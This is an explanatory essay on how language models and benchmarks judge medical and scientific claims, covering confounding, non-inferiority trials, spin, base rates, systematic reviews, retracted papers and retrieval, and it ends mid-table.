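Douglas and colleagues studied patients who were not randomly assigned to surgery, so those who had it may have differed from those who didn't in ways that also affect diabetes, a problem known as confounding. To reduce it, the researchers matched each of 3,882 surgery patients with an obese patient who had a similar estimated chance of having surgery, based on factors such as existing illnesses, drug treatment and smoking. They could match only on what the medical records contained, so they would have missed other differences, for example if surgery patients were more determined to change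 their diet or had been diabetic for less time.

"Improves" is a causal claim, unlike "associated with". The researchers conclude in their abstract that surgery "is associated with" weight loss, but in the article's conclusion they write that it "leads to" weight loss. They also estimate that surgery could have resolved diabetes in 107,807 people in England, "assuming the associations we report are causal".

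The claim is probably true. Confounding would have to be extremely strong to produce a ninefold difference, and Douglas and colleagues point out that the main evidence for the surgery comes from randomized trials. But a model told to judge only by the abstract can't use those trials. The label is right if "supports" means that the abstract makes the claim more believable. But if it means that the abstract establishes the claim, a careful model should answer "not enough information", which would count as an error on SciFact.

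"Resolution" also has a looser meaning here than the word suggests, and a model can't learn this from the evidence sentence. Douglas and colleagues counted diabetes as resolved if the patient's records listed it as resolved or if the patient had been off diabetes drugs for at least six months. Of the 321 surgery patients in this group, 236 had later measurements of HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar, and 92 of those had at least one reading of 6.0% or higher.

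### A trial without a significant difference

In the surgery study, the doubt is about confounding rather than chance. Chance is the concern in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026), which reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system helped detect cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images.

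The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cases against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18, p = 0.41). The absolute difference was 0.21 fewer cases per 1,000 with AI, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

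| Claim | Verdict on the trial's evidence |
|---|---|
| Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group | Supports, as a description of these women |
| AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers | Not enough information, because the rate could be up to 18% higher |
| AI-supported screening does not reduce interval cancers | Not enough information, because the rate could be up to 35% lower |
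| AI-supported screening is no worse for interval cancers | Supports, if "no worse" means less than 20% worse |
| AI-supported screening finds a larger share of cancers | Supports (80.5% against 73.8%, p = 0.031) |

Whether the trial supports "no worse" depends on its design. Gommers and colleagues set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This aim makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here less work for radiologists. The margin was 20%, so the upper limit of the ratio's interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. A non-inferiority test tries to reject the assumption that the new method is worse by at least the margin, whereas an ordinary test tries to reject the assumption that the methods are equal.

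The p-value of 0.41 appears to come from the ordinary test for a difference. Judging from the interval, the p-value for the test against the 20% margin would be about 0.02. A model that concludes from "p = 0.41" that the trial failed has therefore applied the usual significance threshold to the wrong test.

Some news reports claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The ASCO Post described the result accurately in one article but gave another the headline *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. If a news agency had published that headline, PubHealth's rule would have labeled it "true".

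### P-values as labels

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) introduced the CliniFact dataset in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*. It has 1,970 pairs of claims and abstracts from 992 clinical trials registered on the US website ClinicalTrials.gov. A program wrote each claim by filling in a template with the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the type of test. One claim is that cilostazol, a drug that prevents blood clots, is "Non-Inferior or Equivalent to Aspirin" in terms of the number of patients who have a first stroke.

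The program labeled most of the claims in two steps. First, it classified a claim as positive if any p-value for the trial's main outcome was below 0.05, and as negative otherwise. Then it checked how the trial's registry entry described the abstract. If the entry listed the abstract as reporting the trial's results, the program labeled a positive claim "evidence" and a negative one "inconclusive". If the entry listed the abstract only as background reading, the program labeled the claim "not enough information".

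The "inconclusive" label is useful because it separates studies that tested a claim without settling it from studies that never tested it. The claim that AI reduces interval cancers would get this label. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* seems to have dropped the "inconclusive" claims when it reused the CliniFact dataset, and so lost this distinction. It used 1,587 CliniFact claims, which is exactly the total for the other two labels.

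The labeling rule has some weaknesses:

- A trial may report several analyses of an outcome. If a treatment has no effect and there are five independent analyses, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.
- As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the rule doesn't check direction. A treatment that was significantly worse than a placebo could be labeled as having evidence of superiority.
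- In a non-inferiority trial, the rule can use the wrong p-value. With p = 0.41, it would label the mammography trial "inconclusive" even for the claim of non-inferiority.

Reviewers corrected the labels of the 394 test claims by hand. Only 80% of the original labels were right. The labels used for training and tuning still contain errors.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned older, smaller models for the task and tested them. One was BioBERT, which had been trained on biomedical papers. They also tested larger language models with and without fine-tuning.

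| Model | Fine-tuned | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Yes | 80.2% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 34.3% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 53.6% | 0.38 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Yes | 51.0% | 0.40 |
| Meditron 70B | Yes | 28.7% | 0.15 |
| Always "not enough information" | | 57.6% | 0.24 |

Every large model was less accurate than the majority baseline. This probably reflects the test's design more than the models' grasp of statistics. The models couldn't reason before answering, because Zhang and colleagues took whichever of the words "TRUE", "FALSE" and "NONE" was most probable as the answer. The word for "inconclusive" was "FALSE", which invites models to confuse inconclusive with false, the mistake that the label should prevent. Meditron's scores are exactly those of a program that answers "TRUE" every time.

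BioBERT did worst on claims labeled "inconclusive". Its published figures imply that it recognized about 33 of these 54 claims (61%), compared with 88% of those labeled "evidence". All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Broader conclusions in summaries

People often read a model's summary of a study and not the study itself. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of the following:

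- described a whole category instead of the people studied ("parental warmth is protective")
- used the present tense
- recommended an action

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of these abstracts had a broad conclusion when the prompt was a simple request and when it included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
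|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Of the four models in the table that received the instruction, all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more summaries with broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant once they try not to, but they didn't test the idea. In a separate comparison on 100 full articles, the models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch* were not.

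Some overgeneralizations are more misleading than others. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated" with less cancer. The study counts this as an overgeneralization, but few readers would draw a different conclusion. In another abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents an association as a cause. The study counts both changes in the same way, so its percentages don't measure how often a summary would mislead someone.

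The study also shows that statistical terms can mislead the researchers who use them. Peters and Chin-Yee describe Llama 3.3's odds ratio of 39 for broad conclusions as a tendency 39 times as strong. In the medical abstracts, 89% of its summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 20% of the originals, so broad conclusions were only about 4.5 times as common in the summaries. The researchers also write that they did not observe the tendency in Claude models, because the difference from the originals was not significant. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained (p = 0.064), only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5, whose difference was significant (p = 0.047).

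The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Most of them generalized more than older ones, so a newer model isn't necessarily more careful about generalizing.

### Spin in trial abstracts

Sometimes the source already contains spin, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how 22 models respond to spin, using 30 abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not significant. Earlier researchers had written a second version of each abstract without spin and replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B".

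In one of these trials, the hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.92 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43). The original abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as B, which is a non-inferiority claim, but it mentions no non-inferiority margin. The rewritten abstract concludes that A "was not more effective". This is also too strong, because the interval is compatible with a reduction in hazard of up to 26%.

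Yun and colleagues asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely treatment A was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the abstracts with spin 3.38 points higher than the versions rewritten without it. Clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study had rated them only 0.71 points higher. The models' larger difference may not be entirely a mistake, because the rewriting changed some of the reported results as well as the wording. A statement that a drug "was not more effective" is a good reason for a low rating.

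Most of the models could detect spin to some extent when asked. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even models that were good at detecting spin rated treatments higher when the abstract contained it. Asking a model to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average difference in ratings from 3.38 to 1.14.

GPT-4o mini's ratings for a trial of cervical cancer testing show the effect of that prompt:

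| Abstract | Result it emphasizes | Rating | Rating after looking for spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| With spin | 14.4% against 11.4% in women with mildly abnormal tests, p = 0.035, one-sided | 7 | 4 |
| Without spin | 21.8% against 19.9% in all women, p = 0.143 | 3 | 2 |

A one-sided p-value counts only differences in the direction the researchers hoped for, and is usually half the ordinary p-value. The ordinary p-value in the first row would be about 0.07, so the result isn't significant by the usual standard. A model has to notice the word "one-sided" to recognize this.

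The effect was weaker in a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields, with an average difference of 1.99 points. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and no experts rated these abstracts for comparison. Yun and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

### What a positive test means

Claims about medical tests are easy to misread because a test's accuracy differs from the chance that a positive result is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 positive results, about 7%,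 are right.

The 1% is the base rate, which people often neglect. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynecologists failed a problem like this.

The answer also depends heavily on specificity, which was 98.5% in the Swedish trial. The number of interval cancers and the sensitivity suggest that roughly 0.8% of the women in the AI group had cancer. At those rates, about 30% of positive screening results would be right, even though the base rate is slightly lower than in the textbook example.

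Models could set up the textbook problem by 2023. In an answer printed in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), ChatGPT-3.5 applied Bayes' theorem, the formula for such problems. It mistakenly added a share of all women (8/1,000) to a share of healthy women (95/990), but this changed the result only from 7.8% to 7.7%. The problem is famous, so the model's training data may have included worked solutions.

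Real questions rarely include the base rate. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models often struggled to recall the base rate and did better when the prompt included it. To check a claim such as "a positive result means you almost certainly have the disease", a model working from memory has to recall how rare the disease is as well as do the calculation.

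Models still had some difficulty with this kind of probabilistic reasoning in 2026. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly, and their few errors were mostly on questions that required such reasoning or covered changing knowledge. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, so asking a second model would not have caught those mistakes.

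### Weighing results that are not decisive

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested newer models on a harder problem, in which related experiments make a claim more or less likely without settling it. One kind of claim is that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results for similar drugs, genes or cells, each with an effect size and a p-value, and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

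The researchers scored the estimates in two ways. The first score is the chance that a model gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Guessing scores 50%, Claude Opus 5 scored 75% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74%. The second is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. Half of the claims are true, and a program that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. Neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that.

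The models could thus rank claims, but the probabilities they gave were too low on average. Base rates partly explain this. Most drugs probably leave most genes unchanged, so a low starting estimate would be reasonable for anyone who didn't know that half of the claims were true. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

On average, all the models became more confident after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, and they changed their estimates little after inconclusive ones. They evidently didn't treat a lack of significance as proof of no effect. Their main fault was changing their estimates by more than the results justified.

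Training can correct much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3 30B, on 32,000 examples from each of three fields of biology. The best version ranked claims correctly 82% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.18. When they left one field out of the training, the model still gave probabilities on a sensible scale for that field, but it lost much of its ability to tell true claims from false ones. It could still judge how far to trust a p-value, but not which experiments were relevant.

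## Conflicting studies and findings that change

Even if a model interprets a study and its statistics correctly, the study may give little reason to believe a claim. Other studies may conflict with it, it may be too weak to provide much evidence, or later research may overturn it. SciFact's labels don't account for any of these possibilities.

### Two abstracts about one treatment

When Wadden and colleagues tried VeriSci on COVID-19 claims, they counted a result as plausible if at least half of its abstracts had a reasonable label and rationale. A result could therefore count as plausible even if its abstracts contradicted each other. This happened with the claim about the antiviral drugs lopinavir/ritonavir and with a claim that the coronavirus can't thrive in warm climates.

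The abstract in favor of lopinavir/ritonavir describes one patient, a 54-year-old man in South Korea whose virus levels fell after he took the drugs, though they might have fallen without treatment. The abstract against the drugs argues for developing new ones and mentions in passing that existing ones had failed. Counting abstracts gives a tie, but neither compares treated patients with untreated ones.

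Large randomized trials later made that comparison. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, 23% of 1,616 hospital patients given the drugs died within 28 days, compared with 22% of 3,424 given usual care. The ratio of the death rates was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.17), which rules out a large benefit. The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial also found no reduction in deaths. Both trials studied hospital patients, so they can't show whether the drugs help people who take them early at home.

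### How reviewers combine and grade studies

A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, according to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers find the relevant studies, judge how far each one can be trusted, combine the results if the studies are similar enough, and grade how certain the overall conclusion is.

One example comes from Cochrane, a non-profit organization that publishes systematic reviews. Its reviewers combined two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol, each with two years of follow-up:

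| Trial | Participants | Relative risk of cholera (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 63,998 | 0.24 (0.19–0.30) | 50.8% |
| Bangladesh | 104,542 | 0.55 (0.41–0.74) | 49.2% |
| Combined | 168,540 | 0.36 (0.16–0.81) | |

The combined figure is an average of the logarithms of the two relative risks. Each trial's weight is proportional to

1 / (SE² + τ²)

where SE is the trial's standard error and τ² estimates how much the true effect varies from trial to trial. The standard errors are 0.11 and 0.15. If the vaccine worked equally well everywhere, τ² would be zero, the Indian trial would get 65% of the weight, and the combined result would be 0.32 with a narrow interval of 0.27 to 0.38. But the trials differ far more than chance would explain. The reviewers' τ² of 0.33 makes the weights almost equal and the interval much wider.

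Both trials support the claim that the vaccine prevents cholera, but their estimates of how well it works differ. This is probably why the reviewers rated this result as moderate certainty and some of the vaccine's other results as high certainty.

The grades come from a system called GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers can lower the grade for five reasons:

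| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Many patients' results are missing |
| Inconsistency | Two vaccine trials find very different effects |
| Indirectness | The claim is about survival, but the studies measured virus levels |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, as in the Swedish mammography trial |
| Publication bias | Companies have probably left disappointing trials unpublished |

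They can also raise the grade, for instance if an observational study finds a very large effect, such as the ninefold difference in diabetes recovery after bariatric surgery.

Grading a study's quality takes judgment. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites an estimate that assessing one study takes 30 to 60 minutes. It also cites a 2024 study in which people and language models agreed on only 61% of ratings for overall risk of bias.

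A high evidence grade doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses a list of 395 medical practices that were standard until randomized trials overturned them.

### Do models reach the reviewers' conclusions?

Polzak and colleagues gave models the same studies that reviewers had used. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. The model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". It reads the studies' abstracts, or the full articles where these are free to reuse.

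DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%, so the two are effectively tied, given a margin of error of about six points either way. The newest models tested are from spring 2025.

Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", an answer they rarely gave. They also did better on questions for which the reviewers had graded the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack skepticism toward weak evidence. However, the two findings overlap, because reviewers mostly reach "uncertain effect" when the evidence is poor. A model that avoids this answer will therefore do worse on poor evidence.

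DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study agreed with the review, but on only 41% where none did. This gap is partly a result of the method. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to determine whether a study agreed, by checking whether the model gave the review's answer after reading that study alone. The second group therefore consists of questions that the model had already gotten wrong with each study by itself.

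Individual cases are better evidence that models miss weaknesses in studies. One trial compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for people exposed to the virus at school. The reviewers answered "uncertain effect" because many staff test results were missing and the interval was wide. All 24 models got this wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning the missing results, and it relied on the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

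Another question is whether the stimulant methylphenidate reduces fatigue, based on a trial in patients with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in patients who took the drug but not in those who took a placebo, so DeepSeek V3 answered "lower". The review's answer is "no difference". A significant change in one group and a nonsignificant change in the other don't show that the groups differ, because the two changes could be almost the same size. All 24 models got this question wrong too.

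MedEvidence's reference answers record "no difference" when reviewers wrote "no significant difference", but a nonsignificant result may only mean that the trials were too small. Models often confused "no difference" with "uncertain effect", and some of their "uncertain effect" answers may have been more careful than the reference.

Telling models to be skeptical didn't solve the problem. A second prompt included a table of evidence levels, from systematic reviews of randomized trials down to expert opinion, and told the model to classify each study before answering. Models still did worse on weaker evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

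Tayebi Arasteh asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind individual clinical claims. The median accuracy was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a claim, was right 47% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that their answers don't reflect.

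The test can't show much about this because the models were given only the findings, which weren't enough to determine most of the grades. More than 96% of the graded claims are findings from single trials, whose grade depends on how the trial's risk-of-bias score ranks against those of other trials in the same database. Always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier.

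### Two documents that disagree

People who search the web for health advice often find one page that recommends a treatment and another that dismisses it. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 920 such pairs of documents, which cover 81 yes-or-no questions with reference answers based on scientific evidence. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

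| Model | From memory | Correct document | Wrong document | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Always "no" | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% | 73.5% |

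GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 13 points depending only on which document came first. A model that weighed the documents by their quality would give the same answer in either order. Meditron3, a medical model, was hardly affected by the order, but it was less accurate when given both documents than when answering from memory.

The scores with only the wrong document are harder to interpret because the prompt required the model to answer from the document, so a model that did so was following instructions. A test of resistance to bad information would have to ask whether the treatment works and let the model contradict the document.

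Some of the documents labeled wrong are more skeptical than those labeled correct. For the question of whether coffee can help people lose weight, the reference answer is "yes" because a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, found that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. The "correct" page describes green coffee as useful for weight loss, and the "wrong" page denies that coffee can "magically" do this. A cautious reader could reasonably trust the "wrong" page more.

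### Labels and models that go out of date

The latest articles in PubHealth date from May 2020, a month before the RECOVERY trial announced its first result. Any PubHealth label for a claim about a COVID-19 drug is therefore based on what fact-checkers or reporters knew before most of the large trials had finished.

Other labels won't change. If an agency reported that Britain would publish its criteria for antibody tests, later research can't make that headline false. SciFact's labels are also more stable. For example, a report about one Korean patient still supports the claim it supported in 2020.

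Models go out of date too, unless someone trains them further or gives them newer texts. In *ScienceMeter*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of updating two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 32B. They collected 5,148 sets of three related papers: one from before the model's training ended, a newer one that cited it, and a still more recent one. For each paper, they generated one claim that it supports and one that it doesn't. They counted a model as knowing a claim only if the model was right and confident.

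In the headline results, the best methods preserved 85.9% of the old claims a model had known, taught it 71.7% of the new ones it hadn't, and let it anticipate 37.7% of claims from the most recent papers, but no single method achieved all three. These figures match the averages from taking the best result for each model and task in computer science, regardless of method. With standard fine-tuning in medicine, Llama kept 85.7% of the claims it had known but learned only 15.4% of the new ones when judging claims.

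ScienceMeter doesn't test what happens when a new paper overturns an old one. It counts a success whenever a model keeps an old claim, but a model should give up an overturned claim, which may be harder than learning something new. When Davidson and colleagues tested models on invented facts, models that learned a changed answer tended to still accept the old one.

Adding newer texts to the prompt helps only if they are well chosen. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested five models on questions about medicines, giving them research abstracts from different years. It concluded that choosing abstracts by their similarity to the question is not enough, because some are outdated or contradict others.

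### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws it from the scientific record, and readers should no longer rely on it as evidence. The finding isn't necessarily false; a plagiarized finding, for example, may well be correct. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 27% of the notices for a large set of retracted papers cited errors or unreliable results, 11% plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication.

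Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. It contains nearly half of the retracted health and biology papers that Gracia searched for. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model did almost all of the checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool.

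Models may also fail to recall retractions that they learned about in training. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Without web access, the models identified only 12–18% of these papers as retracted. They wrongly described only about 0.1% of other papers as retracted, so they did have some knowledge of retractions. Many answers stated that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction, so the models had apparently relied on the prompt rather than on their training.

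Thelwall also asked the models whether papers contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the papers in each of eight journals, so its answers don't help anyone decide which studies to trust.

Models seldom mention a retraction unless asked. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

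Chatbots that can search the web do better, though not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, the relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 handled all five requests correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed to researchers, did so for none. This is a strict measure, since one bad answer out of five counts as failure. In the overviews and article lists alone, ChatGPT 5 presented a retracted paper without a warning in three of the 15 cases and SciSpace in eight.

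*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) asked three models which study had reached a particular conclusion about stem cells. In all 93 cases, the study was a retracted paper.

| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

*Dead Science Walking* cites this study as showing that the models used 84 of the 93 retracted papers. But the models were asked for those papers, so naming one was correct. Their error was not mentioning the retraction. DeepSeek used almost no retracted papers only because it rarely found a real paper.

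Clear labels might prevent many of these mistakes. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from European Union law and asked which one applied. The models chose correctly 53% of the time without labels, and 93% when each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction. Such labels make the question easy, and Gracia didn't repeat the test with retracted papers, but the result suggests that the models erred mainly because they lacked information about which version was current.

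### Real studies, false conclusions

People also cite sound studies for things they don't show. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Missci*, reconstructed 184 arguments of this kind from articles on the fact-checking site Health Feedback. One is for the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study behind it did find that a related drug, chloroquine, reduced coronavirus infection. But it used cells in a dish, and the virus was the one that causes SARS. The argument works only with two hidden assumptions, that a drug that works in cells also works in people and that the two viruses respond alike:

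what the study found + false assumptions → the claim

In the Missci test, a model receives the claim, the finding and a detail that undermines the argument, such as the use of cell cultures. It has to state the false assumption and name the type of fallacy. Glockner and colleagues describe GPT-4's results as promising but the task as difficult. People find it difficult too. On average, a single annotator found 72.5% of the gaps that the annotators together identified in an argument.

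Missci makes the task easier by giving the model the crucial detail in a fact-checker's summary. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces these summaries with passages from the studies themselves. The chloroquine passage reports that high concentrations blocked up to 94% of infections. The main clue that this didn't happen in patients is the phrase "Vero E6 cells", which refers to a line of monkey kidney cells that laboratories use to grow viruses.

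GPT-4 was fairly good at finding the passage a false claim was based on. It ranked a correct passage first 74% of the time, compared with 36% for a random order. But fact-checking models had trouble using the passages to refute the claims, and the passages could mislead language models into accepting the claims as true.

The passage may not be enough to refute the claim. Under SciFact's rules, an experiment on cells neither supports nor refutes a claim about patients, so the label should be "not enough information". That label is accurate, but a reader would not learn from it that someone has misused the study. Explaining the gap between the study and the claim would be more useful. A later project, *MisSynth* (2025), trains models on synthetic examples to classify the fallacies in the Missci dataset.

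### Who decides the correct answer

Every test of how well a language model verifies claims relies on someone's judgment of what is true. Testers often use official guidance, which can change. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised its page on vaccines and autism, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics rejected the change and cited more than 40 studies, involving over 5.6 million people, that had found no link.

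If a test took its labels from the CDC, its label for "vaccines do not cause autism" would have changed overnight from "supports" to "not enough information". A model that answered "supports" both times would have been marked right before the change and wrong after it, even though the research was the same.

The new wording also sets a standard that no study can meet, because studies can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. They can only show that it is unlikely to be larger than a certain size. For example, a 2019 Danish study of about 657,000 children compared those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with those who hadn't. The hazard ratio for autism was 0.93 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.02), so the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 2%. The study covers only one vaccine, but its result is much more informative than "not ruled out".

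There is still a good case for using official guidance. Health agencies have experts who weigh the whole body of research. The best model in MedEvidence disagreed with reviewers on this task more than a third of the time. Guidance also gives one answer that testers can look up, and doctors and patients are supposed to act on it. But it differs between countries, it can lag behind research, and officials can change it for reasons other than evidence.

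The research literature doesn't depend on any one government, and anyone can check the reasoning behind a conclusion drawn from it. But it includes the Korean case report and thousands of retracted papers along with the large trials. Testers therefore have to decide which studies count, and a tester who chooses freely can justify almost any label. Systematic reviews limit this freedom by explaining how the reviewers chose and graded the studies, although reviews also go out of date.

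The better reference depends on the claim. The agency's current page settles a claim about guidance, such as "The CDC recommends this vaccine." For a claim about the world, such as "This vaccine causes autism," a recent systematic review is a better reference than any agency's summary. The label should include its source and date, so that testers can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that learned from a different version. When authorities disagree, a single verdict also hides the disagreement, which readers need to know about. A model asked about vaccines and autism should get credit for explaining that the CDC changed its page and that large studies have found no link.

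## Retrieved evidence compared with memory

Language models lack some health and science facts, fail to recall others and have learned some that are now out of date. The usual remedy is retrieval, which lets a model read the facts it lacks. This works only if the collection contains the evidence, the search finds it and the model interprets it correctly. The results must also not lead the model away from a correct answer it could have given from memory.

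### When the collection lacks the evidence

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared document titles to estimate how much of the evidence behind four datasets appears in MEDIC, a collection of 30.3 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and the reference work StatPearls. GPT-5.4 then judged each claim using ten passages from the best of the paper's search methods.

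| Dataset | Share of its evidence in MEDIC | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 90% | 0.67 |
| SciFact-Open | 81% | 0.73 |
| HealthVer | 42% | 0.39 |
| CovidFact | 14% | 0.50 |

Scores were higher where MEDIC contained most of the evidence, but F1 also depends on the share of claims that are false. That share probably explains why F1 was higher on CovidFact, which pairs COVID-19 claims with web pages, than on HealthVer. In CovidFact, 68% of claims are false, compared with 18% in HealthVer.

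PubHealth is an even worse match for a medical collection because many of its claims come from the news. For example, no research abstract can show whether families told US lawmakers about deaths from heparin.

For *Self-RAG*, an early retrieval system tested on PubHealth, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained two sizes of Llama 2 to decide when to search. The model outputs a marker for whether it needs a search. If it does, it reads several passages separately and writes an answer from each. It then adds markers for whether the passage is relevant, whether it supports the answer and how useful the answer is, and the system uses these to choose among the answers. On PubHealth, search results helped ordinary models little, while Self-RAG scored higher than the ChatGPT of the time. Self-RAG's higher score can't be attributed to retrieval alone, because its models also had further training.

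*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) tested models on 1,752 claims from five datasets and searched only PubMed. The table shows the average macro-F1 of three language models that output only a label.

| Source of the claims | Claims | From memory | With PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
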